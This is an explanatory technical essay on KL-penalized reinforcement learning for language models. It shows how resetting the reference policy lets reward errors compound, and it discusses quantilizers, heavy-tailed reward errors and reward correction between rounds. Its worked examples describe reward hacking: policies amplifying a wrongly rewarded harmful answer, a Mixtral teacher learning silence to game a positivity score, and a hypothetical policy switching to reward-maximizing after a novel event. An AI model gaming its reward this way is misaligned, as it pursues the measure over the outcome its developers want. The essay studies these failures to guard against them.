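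Huang and colleagues ran both methods on a variation of the constructed problem, again with exact gradients. With a fixed reference, reward plateaued for a long time while coverage collapsed, whereas the run with a reset every 100 steps kept improving. This confirms the mechanism on a problem designed to produce it, but doesn't show how often such problems arise with language models. The summarization results fit the theory, since strong penalties with resets beat weak penalties without them. But Ackermann and colleagues didn't measure the probability of the best summaries, so the cause there may be different.

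### Total drift after repeated resets

A reset that restores progress also removes the limit on how far the policy can move from the base. With a fixed reference, rewards that differ by at most 1, and β = 0.3 (the value in the summarization test), no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 28. With resets, seven converged stages fit into 1,500 steps and raise that limit to about 14 billion.

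The penalty reported during training doesn't show this drift, because it measures only the movement since the last reset. A trainer who keeps a copy of the base policy can still measure the total divergence from it, and Ackermann and colleagues plot their summarization results against this total.

Retraining the reward model makes the choice of reference more important. A reward model trained on the base policy's answers may become unreliable as the policy changes, so some trainers collect new comparisons from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Resetting the reference keeps the mistakes of earlier reward models in the exponent, as in any moving-prior loop, while a fixed reference leaves only the newest reward model there. Ackermann and colleagues did not retrain their reward model, so the benefit they found came from changing the reference alone.

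A trainer can get the easier optimization that resets allow and still limit drift by setting the number of resets in advance, or by applying a second, smaller penalty for diverging from the base policy across all resets.

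## How repeated reweighting magnifies reward errors

Limits on drift matter most when the reward is wrong. If the reward overrates a harmful answer, every round makes that answer more common, and the main protection is that the base policy rarely gave it. That protection depends on how far the answer's probability can grow.

### Bounding harm without measuring it

Let h(y) be the harm that answer y does, a number that is never negative and that the trainer may not know. Suppose no answer is more than M times as likely under the trained policy π as under the base policy. Then

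Σ π(y)h(y) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y)] h(y) ≤ M Σ π₀(y)h(y)

so the trained policy does at most M times as much harm on average as the base policy. The safety argument needs the base policy's average harm to be small and M to be modest. For exponential weights, M is exp((r_max − r_min)/β) after one round and exp(k(r_max − r_min)/β) after k rounds.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule with this kind of guarantee. Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

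If a trainer fits a model to the quantilizer's choices and then quantilizes that model, the limits multiply. As with any rule that keeps a top fraction, k exact rounds keep the top q^k of the original distribution, so an answer can become up to 1/q^k times as likely as it was originally. At q = 0.1, this limit rises from 10-fold after one round to 1,000-fold after three. A harmful answer that the trusted distribution gives once in 100,000 times could then appear once in 10,000 times after one round and once in 100 after three. It reaches these rates if it ranks near the very top, where a mistaken reward would put it.

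MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where one quantilizer makes many decisions, each from the same trusted distribution. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the trusted total. But if harm requires three particular choices in a row, their joint probability can grow by a factor of 1/q³, even without retraining.

The guarantee also assumes that answers can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. The online essay *when to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps a lower bound on the outcome. Suppose one base answer in a thousand does great harm and another does equal good, so that their effects cancel. A quantilizer might keep the harmful answer and discard the other. Exponential weights never remove an answer, but they can shrink its probability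 by a factor that also compounds over rounds. This objection therefore applies to either kind of reference, and becomes more serious with each moving-prior round.

### The running example with a mistaken reward

In the four-answer example, suppose D's reward of 2 is a mistake and its true value is −5. The other rewards are correct, so the true values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1. The table shows moving-prior iteration at β = 1. D's growth is its probability divided by its base probability of 0.01.

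| Rounds | Average reward | Average true value | D's growth | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 13.6 | 55 |
| 3 | 1.28 | −0.99 | 32 | 403 |
| 4 | 1.56 | −2.47 | 58 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 1.79 | −3.74 | 79 | 22,026 |

The first round raises the average true value because B and C add more to it than D subtracts. The second round lowers the average true value to far below the base policy's, although the average reward rises as much as in the first round. From the third round on, the limit exceeds 100, the most that D can grow, so it no longer restricts D.

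A short calculation explains the turn. If v(y) is the true value of an answer, differentiating its average along the path of policies gives

dv̄/dc = Cov(v, r)

where c is the reward exponent and the covariance is under the current policy. At the start it is +0.15, because most of the variation is between A and the two good answers, and the reward ranks those correctly. After one round it is −0.09, because D is now common enough to outweigh them. So a reward can be a good guide to the base policy's answers and a bad guide to the answers of a policy trained on it.

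Once a fixed-reference run at β = 1 has converged, its true value stays at 0.40 however long training continues. A fixed reference can still give bad results if β is too low. The best β here is about 1.3, any β below 0.75 gives a result worse than the base policy, and β = 0.2 gives the same −3.74 as five rounds with a moving prior. A trainer using a fixed reference can make this mistake only when choosing β, but with a moving prior, a trainer who chose β sensibly can still make it by running one more round.

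Quantilizing is even more sensitive to repetition here. With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the base policy consists of D's 1 percent and another 9 percent from B and C, so D's share becomes 10 percent and the true value is again 0.40. A second round keeps only the top 1 percent of the base policy. That is all D, so the true value falls to −5.

### When a small KL divergence is not enough

The growth limit depends on the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and many reward models have no fixed maximum. Trainers often monitor the KL divergence from the base policy instead, but this is a much weaker check on rare behaviour. If the base policy produces a behaviour once in a million samples, a policy only 1 nat away could produce it more than 9 percent of the time.

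Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this gap matters. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as the true value plus an error and examine how the error is distributed under the base policy. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

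For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above one million occur once in a trillion answers. If a policy raises their probability to one in a thousand and leaves the rest almost unchanged, its average reward rises by about 1,000 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above ten billion to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 100,000 and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The average true value hardly changes in either case if its distribution has a lighter tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines whether optimizing the measure can backfire.

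This objection applies even to a fixed reference. With an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy is infinite for every β, so the fixed-reference target doesn't exist. A language model with limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so the average is finite, but the target can still concentrate on a few answers with extreme scores. It is less certain that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the reward.

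A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules out this failure but not the one in the running example, where every reward is between 0 and 2. Bounding a reward can also introduce new errors. If a developer caps the rewards of a stock-trading system, for instance, a large loss and a ruinous one get the same reward, so the system doesn't learn to distinguish them.

With a lighter tail, repetition alone can cause the breakdown. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability exp(−3t). Reweighting by exp(c·r) changes the 3 to 3 − c, so the average reward becomes 1/(3 − c). Each round at β = 1 adds 1 to c, which raises the average from 0.33 to 0.5 after one round and 1 after two. In the third round the total weight is infinite. With a finite set of answers the total stays finite, but the policy would start to move towards its few highest-scoring answers, however rare they were at first. The average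 reward of the fixed-reference target at β = 1 stays at 0.5.

Compounding is harmless under more favourable assumptions. If the true value and the error are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each round at β = 1 raises both averages by 1. Half of the reward gain is then an increase in true value, and further rounds keep helping even though there is no limit on how much an answer's probability can grow. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version for light-tailed, independent errors, in which the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

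Independence between the error and the true value is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre answers. With exponential weights, the average true value levels off at 1, while in the independent case it reaches 10 after ten rounds. They suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in earlier experiments on reward models.

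They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. A direct search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that giving the best one 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny share of possible strings, and a light-tailed reward can still have errors that depend on the answer.

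### A base policy that imitates safe people

The safety argument also depends on the base policy rarely doing harm. This may not be true of a language model trained on internet text, because it has learned from harmful text as well as good advice. Even a model trained only on the behaviour of trustworthy people is an approximation of them, and a penalty keeps the policy near that approximation.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5 percent because it can't rule it out. The model is still a close imitation, since the KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.005. But a policy identical to the model sometimes takes that action, so the KL divergence from the policy to the people is infinite.

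Their main theorem concerns new situations and an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that starts maximizing reward after some event that has never happened. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no earlier data can distinguish them. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event happens, a policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward while adding a total of about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour lasts.

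More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

Reward errors affect training with either kind of reference. A fixed reference can keep wrongly rewarded behaviour rare if β is large enough relative to the rewards for a whole episode, but with a moving reference, the limit on how common that behaviour can become rises every round.

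One experiment tested part of the theory with the language model Mixtral, which served as the base policy for a "teacher" and also wrote the replies of a "student". The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The experimenters first tried a constant penalty per token, but either the reward outweighed it or the teacher learned nothing. They therefore gave the teacher a strict KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

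With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing and earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. The teacher used most of its budget at the start, and staying silent after that used almost none. With 10 nats, it managed to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent.

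A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in 22,000 to 100%. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly staying silent. If they are right, the policy moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But it does show that a small budget can be enough for a lasting change in behaviour.

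They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between answers. In the running example, the best use of a total variation budget of 0.1 is to move 0.1 of probability from A to D. This raises D's probability to 0.11 and lowers the true value to −0.16. One round of exponential reweighting produces a policy with a slightly smaller KL divergence from the base policy and a higher average reward than this one, but it raises D's probability to only 0.043.

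They propose changing the reference to a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people it imitates do, so it gives anything they never do a probability of exactly zero. Reweighting leaves zeros unchanged, so even a moving-prior loop would preserve them if every round were exact. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

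### Correcting the reward between rounds

The compounding argument assumes that every round repeats the same mistake. A trainer who reads some answers between rounds may catch the error before it grows further, and larger errors are easier to notice. A sample of forty answers from the base policy has a 33 percent chance of including D, which rises to 82 percent after one round and 99.7 percent after two. A single run at β = 0.2 has no planned stopping points, although a trainer could also inspect the policy partway through.

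How well the correction works depends on the new reward. Suppose the trainer corrects D's reward to its true value of −5 after five rounds. B's reward is now 6 higher than D's, so one correct round cancels the odds that D would gain on B in six mistaken ones. D's probability falls from 79 percent to 0.9 percent, and the average true value rises to 0.94. But if the repaired checker gives D a 0, the same as A, the old exponents keep D 367 times as common as A in every later round, although A was 60 times as common as D in the base policy.

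A late correction to the reward may also fail because the samples no longer include the better answers. After ten rounds with the mistaken reward, D has 99.8 percent of the probability. Two exact rounds with the true values would still repair the policy, but a sample of forty answers has a 93 percent chance of containing only D. All forty answers then earn the same reward, and the policy has no better answer to train on.

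Ackermann and colleagues note that collecting new data from the current policy to update the reward can be costly, which is one reason trainers rely on a KL penalty to the initial model instead. A trainer who has kept the base policy can restart from it with the corrected reward, which removes both the old exponents and the shortage of good answers. In experiments with iterated RLHF, restarting from the base policy was robust, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization.
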